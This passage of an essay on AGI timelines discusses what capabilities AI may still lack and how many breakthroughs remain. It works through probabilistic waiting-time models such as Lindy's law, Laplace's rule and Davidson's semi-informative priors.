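so a system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. In one sequence, the system answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, and someone reorganises the database halfway through. A good learner would need fewer and fewer queries, then notice that some of its knowledge was out of date.

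The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model from a more powerful line, gained 19.5%, though the margins of error overlap. Purpose-built memory systems mostly did worse than plain context. One of them, ACE, gained 8.6% and cost about twice as much to run as the best system. Systems often repeated early mistakes despite feedback. Stronger models have come out since June, and Asawa and colleagues did not test weight updates, so these results are not evidence that better learning requires such updates. But as 2026 ends, the published tests don't yet support Douglas's prediction.

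Others think the obstacle is mainly practical. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to Patel that people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but he sees both as differences of degree, and AI is improving at both. He suspects that companies haven't done more to make AI learn this way because other improvements have been easier. He also doubts that AI needs to match people's learning efficiency, since it can practise on far more data and share what it learns among all its copies. He expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people.

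Kokotajlo imagines the transition as a series of stopgaps, in which a company retrains its model on recent work every week and later every day, until a more elegant method replaces the retraining. He gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expects AI to speed up the research. He and Patel therefore disagree more about how much AI will contribute to that research than about what is missing.

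### What would settle it

Byrnes proposed a test that would nearly settle the question. A developer would train an LLM from scratch on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, put linear algebra textbooks in its context window, and ask it difficult questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes predicted that the model would fail, no matter how long its chain of thought. Nobody had run the test when he wrote.

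A fair version of the experiment would need two more models. One would train on the full data, to show that a model of that size can answer the questions. The other would train without linear algebra and then update its weights on the textbooks. If the model with only the textbooks in context did nearly as well as the fully trained one, Byrnes would be wrong and longer context might be enough. If it failed and the updated model succeeded, AI would need to learn by updating its weights, but known methods would suffice, and the delay would come from cost and engineering. There would be good reason to think a new learning algorithm is missing only if both the in-context model and the updated model failed. The experiment would be expensive, because so much science and programming uses linear algebra that removing it would remove a large part of the data. Byrnes expects someone to invent a new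 algorithm eventually, and his account of how suddenly it might arrive bears on how much warning there would be.

Patel's complaint calls for a longer test that depends less on special training. An agent would do one job for six months beside a new human employee, with the same feedback, and assessors would compare how much each improved. An agent that relied on context would probably improve quickly at first, and the result would depend on whether it kept improving after its context window filled. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, weight updates alone outperformed context alone only on the database tasks, and only slightly. That stream had about twice as many tasks as any other. This could be a faint hint that weights matter more as experience accumulates, or it could reflect something peculiar to databases. Streams of a few dozen tasks are too short to show which.

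## How many breakthroughs remain, and can anyone count them?

LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and the advocates of continual learning each think AI lacks something specific. Fewer people have estimated how many new ideas it would take to supply everything missing, and most of their estimates are small.

### The numbers people give

In the interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He allowed that scaling existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed, he would say it won't be. His candidates were continual learning, better memory, context windows that store only what matters, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He later called world models essential too. Since these are at least five missing abilities, he must expect one breakthrough to provide several of them, or ordinary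 improvements to provide the rest. It is plausible that one breakthrough could provide several, since a good method for deciding what to remember would help with memory, context and continual learning.

Unlike LeCun, Hassabis is sure that today's large pre-trained models will be a key component of AGI. He is only unsure whether AGI will need other components too.

He expected AGI in five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036, though a year earlier he had said three to five. Ten years is a long time to allow for one or two ideas, but he sets a high bar for AGI. It would need every cognitive ability that people have shown, including Einstein's ability to come up with general relativity and Picasso's to create a new kind of art, as well as an athlete's physical skill. Someone who only wanted AI to match a typical professional could reasonably count fewer missing ideas.

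In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that there is another architecture to find, as big an improvement as the transformer was over LSTMs, the older networks that read text one item at a time. Marcus presented this as a concession that AGI needs major breakthroughs, and contrasted it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier to know how to build AGI. But in the words Marcus quoted, Altman didn't say that AGI requires a new architecture. He could consistently believe that a better one exists and that AGI would arrive without it, though later or at greater cost.

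Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a longer list in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He thought AI needed conceptual breakthroughs in four areas:

- understanding language and common sense
- learning concepts and theories cumulatively, so that each builds on earlier ones
- discovering high-level actions, so that a system can plan in large steps
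- managing its own mental activity, which means choosing what to think about.

At the other extreme, some people think that no new idea is needed. *Position* (2026), which favours systems of AI agents as the route to AGI, quotes two statements of this view, though neither goes quite that far. In 2022 Reed and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that scaling data, compute and parameters can produce an agent that does many tasks and learns more of them from little extra data, but they did not claim that it would match people at everything. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that the LLMs of the time had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI, which leaves room for less important parts to be missing.

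Differences over the definition of AGI explain only part of this disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues treat the limits of current approaches as one of the main points in dispute. They note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

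### What the AAAI survey asked

The most widely cited survey on the question comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which polled its community as part of a study by 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

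The survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. They were volunteers, so they don't necessarily represent AI researchers, and presumably few had worked on the largest models.

Respondents also chose which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose the public perception of AI, and 31% chose embodied AI, which includes robots. If the share who chose AGI was in this range, about 150 to 260 people answered the question on scaling. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the AAAI report, warns readers to keep this self-selection in mind. Most news coverage didn't mention it. TechSpot, for example, reported the 76% as a share of all 475 researchers.

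TechSpot also said the question was about adding more computing power and data to current models, which is narrower than "current AI approaches". Respondents could have taken "current AI approaches" to mean the LLMs of 2024 or all of machine learning. The first reasoning models had appeared only months before the report came out. Someone who considered them a new approach could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI from systems that companies were already building.

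The question did not cover how many ideas are missing, how large they are or how long they will take to find. Someone who thinks AI needs one new training technique and someone who wants to replace neural networks altogether could both have answered "very unlikely".

The survey's question about symbolic AI came closest to asking what is missing. Of the respondents, 61.8% estimated that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reported that the vast majority did not expect neural networks alone to reach human level. But it is unclear what the percentage of symbolic techniques measures. Claude Code, for example, is almost entirely conventional software by lines of code but almost entirely a neural network by amount of calculation.

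The panel's own chapters show less scepticism than the headline figure. The chapter on reasoning lists as an open question whether AGI-level reasoning requires further breakthroughs beyond LLMs and symbolic methods. The chapter on embodied AI suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for a robot with human-level abilities, and reports no intrinsic obstacle so far.

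### Why the number depends on the unit

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to modern LLMs: neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022), and chains of thought (2024). He treats them as an evolutionary tree and asks which one will be the latest common ancestor of LLMs and AGI. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is a neural network, and probably deep learning. He says LeCun and Marcus think the field took a wrong turn at the transformer. If they are right, AGI would need a replacement for the transformer but could keep what came before it.

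In 2018, the Median Group, whose forecasting model treats AI progress as an accumulation of insights, drew up a far longer list. The forum post *More Insight Timelines* describes it as a timeline of all the insights that current AI required, going back about 2,000 years to China's Han dynasty. The list may start there because mathematicians of that period could already solve systems of linear equations by the method now called Gaussian elimination.

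Both lists describe the same history in units of different sizes. Alexander counts the transformer as one idea, but its inventors combined several. Researchers had already used attention for translation in 2014. Residual connections, which let information skip past layers, date from 2015, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, from 2016. A finer list would give each its own entry. Alexander also leaves out backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, although developers use it to train every modern deep network.

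"One or two breakthroughs" therefore means little unless we know how large a breakthrough Hassabis has in mind. If he means ideas as large as Alexander's landmarks, the field has found six of the seven or eight it needs, which is 86% or 75%. If he means ideas the size of those on a list that already has 200 entries, the field has found about 99%.

What counts as one breakthrough also affects the forecast. Alexander's landmarks span roughly 74 years and are about 15 years apart on average. At that pace, two more would take about 30 years, and at the pace since 2017 they would take seven. Progress may have sped up, because far more people now work on AI, but the recent landmarks may also be smaller. Chains of thought, for example, began as a prompting trick and are on the same list as deep learning, though a historian writing in 2050 might leave them out.

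Even whether the count is zero or one depends on a judgement about what qualifies as a new idea. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) defined "current methods" as known techniques, with no "qualitatively new ideas", but acknowledged that this definition was imprecise. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train LLMs to reason before they answer. Someone who considers that qualitatively new must conclude that the methods of 2019 lacked at least one idea, while someone who considers it a combination of known techniques can say they lacked none.

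### Gaps and breakthroughs are hard to see in advance

People who list what AI lacks usually describe the weaknesses of the systems they can test. Russell wrote his list the year before GPT-3 appeared. Of his four areas, AI has probably improved most in language and common sense, largely because developers scaled up the transformer, which already existed. His other areas still resemble complaints made in 2026. For example, cumulative learning is close to continual learning, and LeCun's hierarchical planning needs high-level actions.

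More recent lists have also become dated. In *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, told Brodsky that some models could solve gold-medal olympiad problems but still failed at simple arithmetic. She took this as a clear limitation of deep learning. Her argument is weaker now that developers routinely give models calculators and code interpreters. People may therefore count a gap as a missing breakthrough when ordinary work will close it.

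They can also make the opposite mistake and leave out gaps that will become visible only once AI improves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might go beyond human level, describes one possible example, an "abstraction barrier", in which a system pre-trained on human concepts never learns to form new ones from raw data. Nobody would notice this while the system was still catching up with what people already know, but it would matter for AGI in Hassabis's sense, which includes inventing theories like general relativity. The paper also says that nobody can easily predict what a new paradigm would be or how much compute, data and energy it would need, and calls forecasts beyond such a shift "quite vacuous".

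Breakthroughs can be just as hard to recognise once they have happened. MIT Technology Review recounts that people hailed the perceptron, an early neural network from the 1950s, as a first step towards human-level machine intelligence, but by the 1980s the field had decided that neural networks were a dead end. Someone counting the ideas AI needed then would probably have left out the one that later succeeded. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate between languages, and few readers could have known that it would become the basis of nearly all leading AI systems.

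The missing idea may therefore already be in print. Alexander expects that if scaling stalls, the leading companies will spend a few months trying proposals they already have. LeCun has said that few of the ideas in his own design are new. If they are right, AI could need no new ideas, and the remaining work would be to pick the right existing one and make it work. Money and compute would help much more with that than with coming up with a new idea.

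### Four critics, four missing ideas

LeCun wants AI to have world models, and Chollet wants it to use program synthesis. Richard Sutton's Alberta Plan is a research programme for agents that learn continually from their own experience. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of Numenta, bases his approach on the brain. In his Thousand Brains Theory, each column of cells in the cortex learns its own models of objects, and the columns vote on what the brain is perceiving.

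If AGI needs exactly one more idea and the four proposals exclude each other, at most one can be right, so their probabilities of being correct average no more than 25%. Yet all four researchers have been fairly hopeful about their own plans. Chollet has given a timeline of about five years, and Hawkins has said that, optimistically, his plan might take only a few. Sutton has put the chance of understanding intelligence by 2030 at 25%. LeCun is the most cautious. He has said that five to ten years would require everything to go well, which he thought almost certain not to happen.

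The objection is a good reason to discount these dates. It also somewhat weakens the claim the four share, that LLMs lack something essential. They reach that conclusion by different arguments, and an argument that is wrong about what is missing gives little reason to think anything is missing. For example, LeCun's argument about common sense has become weaker as LLMs have acquired more common sense from text, whether or not Chollet is right about learning efficiency.

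But the proposals overlap. LeCun, Sutton and Hawkins all want a system that learns a model of the world and uses it to act, and all four critics want AI to learn more as people do, from less data or from its own experience. The Alberta Plan alone has twelve steps, at least one of which resembles LeCun's planning with a learned model. Each critic may have found part of what is needed. AGI would then require several ideas together, and each plan would take longer than its author expects.

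Another possibility is that any one of several ideas would be enough. Suppose that each of the four plans has a 20% chance of producing AGI by some date, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁴ ≈ 59%

so AGI could be more likely than not even though every plan is a long shot. Armstrong and Sotala wanted good grounds for assuming that any one idea would do. AI has since provided some on narrower problems. Systems with and without a symbolic checker have done well at the mathematical olympiad, and both program search and LLMs with added reasoning made progress on the first ARC test.

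These examples are encouraging, but a single competition or puzzle format is much easier to approach from several directions than the full range of human abilities. The four plans are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently. LeCun's design and the Alberta Plan both require a system to break long tasks into useful subgoals, a problem LeCun has called largely unsolved. If every plan depends on solving that problem, the chance that at least one succeeds could be much closer to 20% than to 59%.

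## How long should one expect to wait for a single unknown idea?

If AGI needs exactly one more idea and nobody knows what it is, a forecaster can still put probabilities on the wait. The simplest way is to assume a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of finding the idea, if it has not been found already, is the same in every year of searching.

Write r for the hazard rate per year, and cut the next t years into n short steps. The chance that the idea arrives in any one step is about rt/n, so the chance that it arrives in none of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt). The chance that the idea arrives within t years is therefore

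1 − exp(−rt)

Suppose new ideas arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate r, which makes them a Poisson process. Scott Alexander's six landmarks on the way to modern LLMs are about 15 years apart on average, so r = 1/15 per year is a reasonable example for ideas of that size. At that rate, there is an 18% chance of another within three years and a 49% chance within ten. The median wait is 10.4 years, shorter than the average of 15, because a few very long waits pull the average up.

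With a constant hazard rate, the remaining wait does not depend on how long one has already waited. If nine years pass without a new idea, the median remaining wait is still 10.4 years, just as a coin that has landed tails nine times is no more likely to land heads on the next toss.

### When nobody knows the rate

Forecasters don't know r, however, and for them nine years without success is evidence that r is low. Suppose that at the start they consider every value of r equally likely (a flat prior). A given r makes s years without success happen with probability exp(−rs), so the high values lose most of their credibility as the years pass. After s years, the probability density for r is s × exp(−rs). Averaging the earlier formula over that density gives

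∫ (1 − exp(−rt)) × s × exp(−rs) dr = 1 − s/(s + t) = t/(s + t)

with the integral running over all r from zero upwards. The chance reaches one half when t equals s. This is Lindy's law, the rule that something which has lasted s years so far should be expected, at the median, to last s years more.

In May 2026, Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* used Lindy's law to argue that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should still take short timelines seriously. Under this law, the median remaining wait equals the time already elapsed, and there is a 25% chance that the wait ends within a third of that time. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally revolutionary idea is nine more years, with a 25% chance of it arriving within three. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, which gives a median of 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. Alexander points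 out that people who expect LLMs alone to reach AGI think it will take about that long too.

The formula also allows for very long waits. If the estimate is based on the time since the transformer, there is a 25% chance that the next such idea takes more than 27 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81. The average wait is infinite because the forecaster never rules out values of r very close to zero. If r were known and the median wait were still nine years, the middle half of the probability would lie between 3.7 and 18 years. Because r is unknown, it lies between 3 and 27 years.

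### Which clock is right?

The expected wait depends heavily on the date from which one starts counting. One option is 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people treat as the beginning of AI research.

| Clock starts with | Years so far | Median further wait | 25% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 9 years | 3 years | 53% |
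| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16 years | 5 years | 38% |
| The Dartmouth conference (1956) | 70 | 70 years | 23 years | 12.5% |

Alexander's two clocks measure the time since the last idea of a certain size. They are right for predicting the next idea of that size, but that idea might not be the one AGI needs. Someone waiting for a particular missing ability should ask how long people have been looking for it. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained about the lack of systematicity in neural networks in 1988, and researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for about as long. A clock started then would read 38 years, which implies a 25% chance of success within about 13 more. Someone who thinks the missing idea is only as big as chains of thought could start the clock in 2024 and expect the idea by 2028.

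The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived Lindy's law without a hazard rate. If the present is a random moment in a wait of T years, and s years have already passed, then the fraction s/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait ends within t more years if that fraction is at least s/(s + t), which has probability t/(s + t). This derivation also shows why the choice of starting year is a problem. If 2026 is a random moment between 2017 and the arrival of the missing idea, it can't also be a random moment between 1956 and the same arrival, because a random moment in the longer period could fall before 2017.

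Tom Davidson's 2021 forecast for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, proposes starting the clock when earlier failures reveal very little about the chance of later success. By this test, a late start makes sense for an idea that works only in very large networks, since nobody in 1975 could have trained one. One of Davidson's alternatives to 1956 is 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. An early start makes more sense for continual learning, because researchers could have demonstrated a good solution on a small network decades ago and didn't.

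Even with the right starting date, Lindy's law gives poor estimates when little time has passed. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have implied a 50% chance that an equally important idea would appear by 2019, and a 91% chance by 2028. Davidson compares this to seeing a month-old building and guessing that it will stand for another month, ignoring that most buildings last much longer. Alexander's estimates rest on only nine years of waiting, so they still depend heavily on the flat prior, which treats a rate of 50 breakthroughs a year as no less likely than one every 50 years.

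### Laplace's rule and Davidson's repair

Davidson began with an older version of the same reasoning. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) calls his answer the oldest Bayesian account of this kind of reasoning after Bayes's own. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance p of success, and assumed at the start that every p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the chance of another success is then (n + 1)/(n + 2).

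For AGI, the trials are years and all of them have failed. After n failures the density for p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and its average, the chance of success in the next year, is 1/(n + 2). It is as if the forecaster had also seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Between 1956 and the end of 2020, AI research went through 64 years without AGI. The chance of 16 more failures, up to the end of 2036, was

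65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

so Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Lindy's law gives the same answer, 16/(64 + 16).

Davidson rejected this figure because scientists at Dartmouth using the rule would have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. These early predictions also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials, compared with 91% for one-year trials. Trial length matters much less after 64 years, when all three lengths give a forecast for 2036 of between 19% and 20%. But the rule's high initial probability still raises that forecast. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a forum post, likewise attributes the rule's tendency to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events to the 50% probability it gives to success on the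 first trial.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, modified the rule so that it no longer depends on how one divides up time. When there have been no successes yet, they advise adding one imaginary success, which again gives t/(s + t). This version still gives high early probabilities.

Davidson's own repair gives the forecaster four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, 1/N, which is the chance of success on the first trial (Laplace's value is 1/2)
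- the number of virtual successes, v, which controls how quickly failures lower that chance (Laplace's value is 1)
- the start time, when the forecaster begins counting failures
- the trial definition, which is what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(N + n/v)

With one virtual success and yearly trials, the chance of success within t more years, after s years of failure, works out as

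t/(N − 1 + s + t)

This is Lindy's law with N − 1 extra years of past failure. Someone who in 1956 gave AGI a 1 in 300 chance of arriving in the first year is in the same position as someone using Lindy's law who had already seen 299 years of failure. With 64 years of failure since 1956 (s = 64) and 16 more years to go (t = 16), the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. The chance is 8.9% if the first-year chance was 1 in 100, and 1.5% if it was 1 in 1,000.

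Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of his report, gives it as 4%, but 4% is the resulting forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have produced a 2036 forecast of about 15%.

With a first-trial probability this low, the other inputs matter much less. Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Moving the start date to 2000 raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%, and moving it to 1945 lowers the forecast to 4.1%. A start date of 5000 BC would reduce the forecast to 0.22%, but that would count a Bronze Age year the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 counted as 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast stayed around 3%.

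The number of virtual successes reflects how firmly the forecaster believes the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1/100, fifty failures reduce the yearly chance to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, and prefers between a half and one virtual success. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, varying the number within that range only moves the forecast between 3.6% and 4.2%. The number matters more for Lindy's law. After s years without success, the chance of succeeding within the next t years becomes 1 − (s/(s + t))ᵛ, where v is the number of virtual successes. With half a virtual success, the median wait is three times s, which would turn Alexander's nine years into 27.

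Davidson's final estimate of 8% is an average over several sets of inputs. In some versions, a trial is a 1% increase in either the total years of work by AI researchers or the compute used for the largest training run. Both were growing fast, so these versions have more trials per year, and they gave central forecasts of 8% and 15%. He described his low and high estimates as quite extreme. The table's third to seventh columns show the weight he gave each assumption before counting any failures.

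| Estimate | First-trial probability (per year) | Start in 1956, not 2000 | Yearly trials | Researcher-year trials | Compute trials | AGI impossible | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/1,000 | 100% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 1/300 | 85% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 8% | 20% |
| High | 1/100 | 20% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 18% | 35% |

Both Laplace's rule and Lindy's law imply that success is certain if people try for long enough. Wagenmakers and colleagues discuss an alternative from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that leaves some probability that the event never happens. Davidson does this by giving some initial weight to AGI being impossible, and that weight grows with every failure. Strangely, starting out very optimistic can then produce a lower forecast. With a 20% initial weight on impossibility and a first-trial probability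 of 1/10, 64 failures raise the weight on impossibility to 67% and leave a 5.9% chance of AGI by 2036. Lowering the first-trial probability to 1/50 raises that chance to 7.9%, because the failures are less surprising.

The 8% is also out of date, since it assumed only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. Davidson calculated that it would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025 either. If only years are counted as trials and 2026 ends without AGI, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 2.6% chance (10/379) of AGI by 2036 and a median wait of 369 years. Laplace's rule gives about 12% by 2036.

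### What should AGI be compared with?

The result depends heavily on the first-trial probability, but it is unclear how anyone could have known that probability in 1956. To estimate it, Davidson looked at four groups of comparable cases, called reference classes, and considered all his arguments from them fairly weak.

He thought the most informative class was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. After adjusting for the failures that such a list leaves out, he settled on a first-trial probability of 1/300 as a conservative estimate, which means a 25% chance of success in the first century. His optimistic estimate was 1/50. A second class, technologies that transformed work and society, gave an upper limit of 1/130, assuming there have been two such transformations in history. He also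 kept the probability below 1/100 because a higher value would predict too many revolutions if applied to every transformative technology that researchers were pursuing in 2020.

Mathematical conjectures, his fourth class, are the closest to a single missing idea and have the best data. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (AI Impacts, 2020) records when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and resolved. Many were still open, so it uses a Kaplan–Meier estimator, which allows for unfinished waits. Suppose one of ten conjectures is proved at age 20. The estimated share that stay open past that age is 9/10. Two of the others are still open but only 30 years old, so they drop out of the calculation after that age. If one of the remaining seven is then proved at age 50, the estimated share that stay open past 50 is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%.

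The waits closely fit a constant hazard rate with a half-life of about 100 years, or about a 0.7% chance of a proof each year and 6.7% over a decade. Davidson, drawing on the same research, used 1/170, or about 0.6% a year. Both figures are well above his 1/300 a year for AGI. However, he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like developing AGI, and he gave this reference class the least weight.

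The fit is also evidence against Lindy's law, at least for mathematics. If some conjectures were much harder than others, the easy ones would be proved early, and the yearly chance of proving one of the rest would keep falling. If the rate is constant, a conjecture's age doesn't help predict how soon someone will prove it. But AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort the data. A conjecture that somebody proves within a month rarely becomes notable, so short waits are likely to be missing, and including them would make the hazard rate start high and fall.

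The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859. A year before Alpöge and Claude proved it, both Lindy's law and the average for conjectures gave it less than a 1% chance of being proved in the next 12 months. One unlikely event doesn't refute a model, but neither calculation could account for changes in mathematicians' tools, which had been under way for some time. Scientific American reported at least two cases in which an LLM produced an original proof of an unsolved Erdős problem (one of the many left by the mathematician Paul Erdős) with little human help, although most of its help with these problems was searching the literature. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls two occasions when GPT 5.6 Pro solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*). The historical rate for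 conjectures is therefore probably too low for mathematics now, and it isn't clear whether the search for AI ideas has sped up as much.

Alexander's landmarks provide a reference class for a single idea of that size. Their average gap of 15 years suggests a first-trial probability of about 1/15. With trials counted from the transformer, Davidson's formula gives a median wait of 14 + 9 = 23 years, a 25% chance within about eight years and a 30% chance within ten. Lindy's law gave a median of nine years, a 25% chance within three and a 53% chance within ten. The five gaps in the list are some evidence about the rate, so they would justify using more than one virtual success, which would move the median down towards the 10.4 years of the constant-rate model. But Alexander chose the landmarks in hindsight, and a stricter list would have longer gaps. For an idea as big as the transformer, a median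 of 10 to 25 years is easier to defend than nine, and Lindy's 25% chance within three years looks somewhat too high.

### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

On the LessWrong forum, a commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected to the whole approach because a constant chance per trial implies that researchers are in the same position after each failure as before. The commenter was willing to treat the development of AGI as a series of trials, but thought that no trial was clearly the first and that the first trial's probability could not be used to estimate the later ones. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly argues that improving technology ought to make AGI more likely over time.

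Another commenter replied that research often does work like a lottery. Thomas Edison tried thousands of plant materials as filaments for his light bulb. Carbonised cotton thread would have worked if he had tried it first, and each failure left him with about the same chance on the next attempt. The critic answered that Edison's experiments were only the last stage. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even with thousands of people working for centuries. Humphry Davy made a short-lived one in the early nineteenth century, and the first patent came about 40 years before Edison's. On this account, the chance of success was zero for most of history and rose slowly as materials and electrical theory improved, until success was nearly inevitable.

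The critic is right about how inventions happen, but Davidson's probabilities describe what a forecaster should believe, and a forecaster may not know where the threshold is. Even if the light bulb becomes inevitable in a particular year, someone who has no idea which year should spread their probability smoothly over many years. Gott's derivation does this without assuming a constant chance. Davidson also tested a version in which AGI requires several achievements, so that success is almost impossible at first. After a few decades of research, the yearly chance of success in that version was within about a factor of two of the simple model's.

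This defence works only for someone who cannot tell how close the threshold is. Edison's contemporaries could see that bulbs were lasting longer and that rival inventors were getting close, so a forecaster who only counted the years since Davy would have done badly. Davidson deliberately ignored such evidence. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much research effort and compute had been used each year, and that AGI had not arrived. He said in 2021 that this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the AI of the time was so far from AGI. Ignoring this evidence may now make them too low, because by 2026 AI could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

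## What changes when several ideas are needed and research effort grows?

If AGI needs two or three new ideas, the wait will probably be longer than for one. How much longer depends on whether researchers can look for them all at once. More researchers would shorten the wait, unless the ideas also became harder to find. These effects are large enough to change whether AGI is likely by a given date.

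### One after another, or all at once

Suppose each missing idea has a hazard rate r of 0.1 a year, so that finding it takes ten years on average. The single-idea formula, 1 − exp(−rt), then gives a 63% chance of finding a given idea within ten years.

Researchers can look for some ideas in parallel. World models and continual learning, for example, already have separate groups working on them. If success in one search has no effect on the others, the chances multiply, and the chance of having k ideas within t years is

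(1 − exp(−rt))ᵏ

That is 40% for two ideas and 25% for three.

Other ideas have to come in order. Nobody could train a language model to reason before answering until there were good language models. If nobody can look for the second idea until someone has found the first, there are two ways to lack the full pair after t years. One is that nobody has found the first idea, which has probability exp(−rt). The other is that someone found it after u years, but nobody found the second in the t − u years that remained. The probability density for that is

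r × exp(−ru) × exp(−r(t − u)) = r × exp(−rt)

This doesn't depend on u, so adding it up over all values of u from 0 to t gives rt × exp(−rt). The chance of having both ideas is therefore

1 − exp(−rt) × (1 + rt)

or 26% after ten years. A third idea in the sequence adds (rt)²/2 inside the last bracket, which lowers the chance to 8%.

| Ideas needed | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Median wait |
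|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 26% | 63% | 95% | 7 years |
| Two in parallel | 7% | 40% | 90% | 12 years |
| Two in sequence | 4% | 26% | 80% | 17 years |
| Three in parallel | 2% | 25% | 86% | 16 years |
| Three in sequence | 0.4% | 8% | 58% | 27 years |

If AGI requires several ideas instead of one, the chance of reaching it soon falls far more than the chance of reaching it eventually. Requiring three ideas in sequence instead of one makes success within three years about 70 times less likely, but success within 30 years is still more likely than not.

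The formulas also show how fast ideas must arrive for a forecast to hold. Hassabis, for example, forecasts AGI in five to ten years, with one or two more breakthroughs needed. Even odds of one breakthrough within ten years require a hazard rate of about 0.07 per year, or one such idea every 14 years, which is close to the average gap between Scott Alexander's landmarks. Even odds of two in sequence require a rate of about 0.17, or one every six years.

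Longer lists of missing ideas make near-term AGI look very unlikely. The forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* names six problems that researchers must solve: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If each has a hazard rate of 0.1 per year, the chance of solving all six within ten years is 6% if researchers work on them in parallel and less than 0.1% if they work on them one after another. But the six overlap, and if a method that generalised well also made AI reliable and able to learn from little data, only four separate problems would remain and the parallel figure would rise to 16%. The post also claims that LLMs have made no progress on any of the six, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra working out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people.

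In one model of whole brain emulation that Epoch AI reviewed, four requirements are pursued in parallel, and emulation arrives once all are met. The requirements are fast enough computers, a project with the money to use them, good enough brain scans, and enough neuroscience to run the emulation. The chance of emulation in this model is 1% by 2030, 25% by 2050 and 88% by 2100. The model treats the four requirements as independent, but Epoch AI points out that better scanning would probably speed up the neuroscience.

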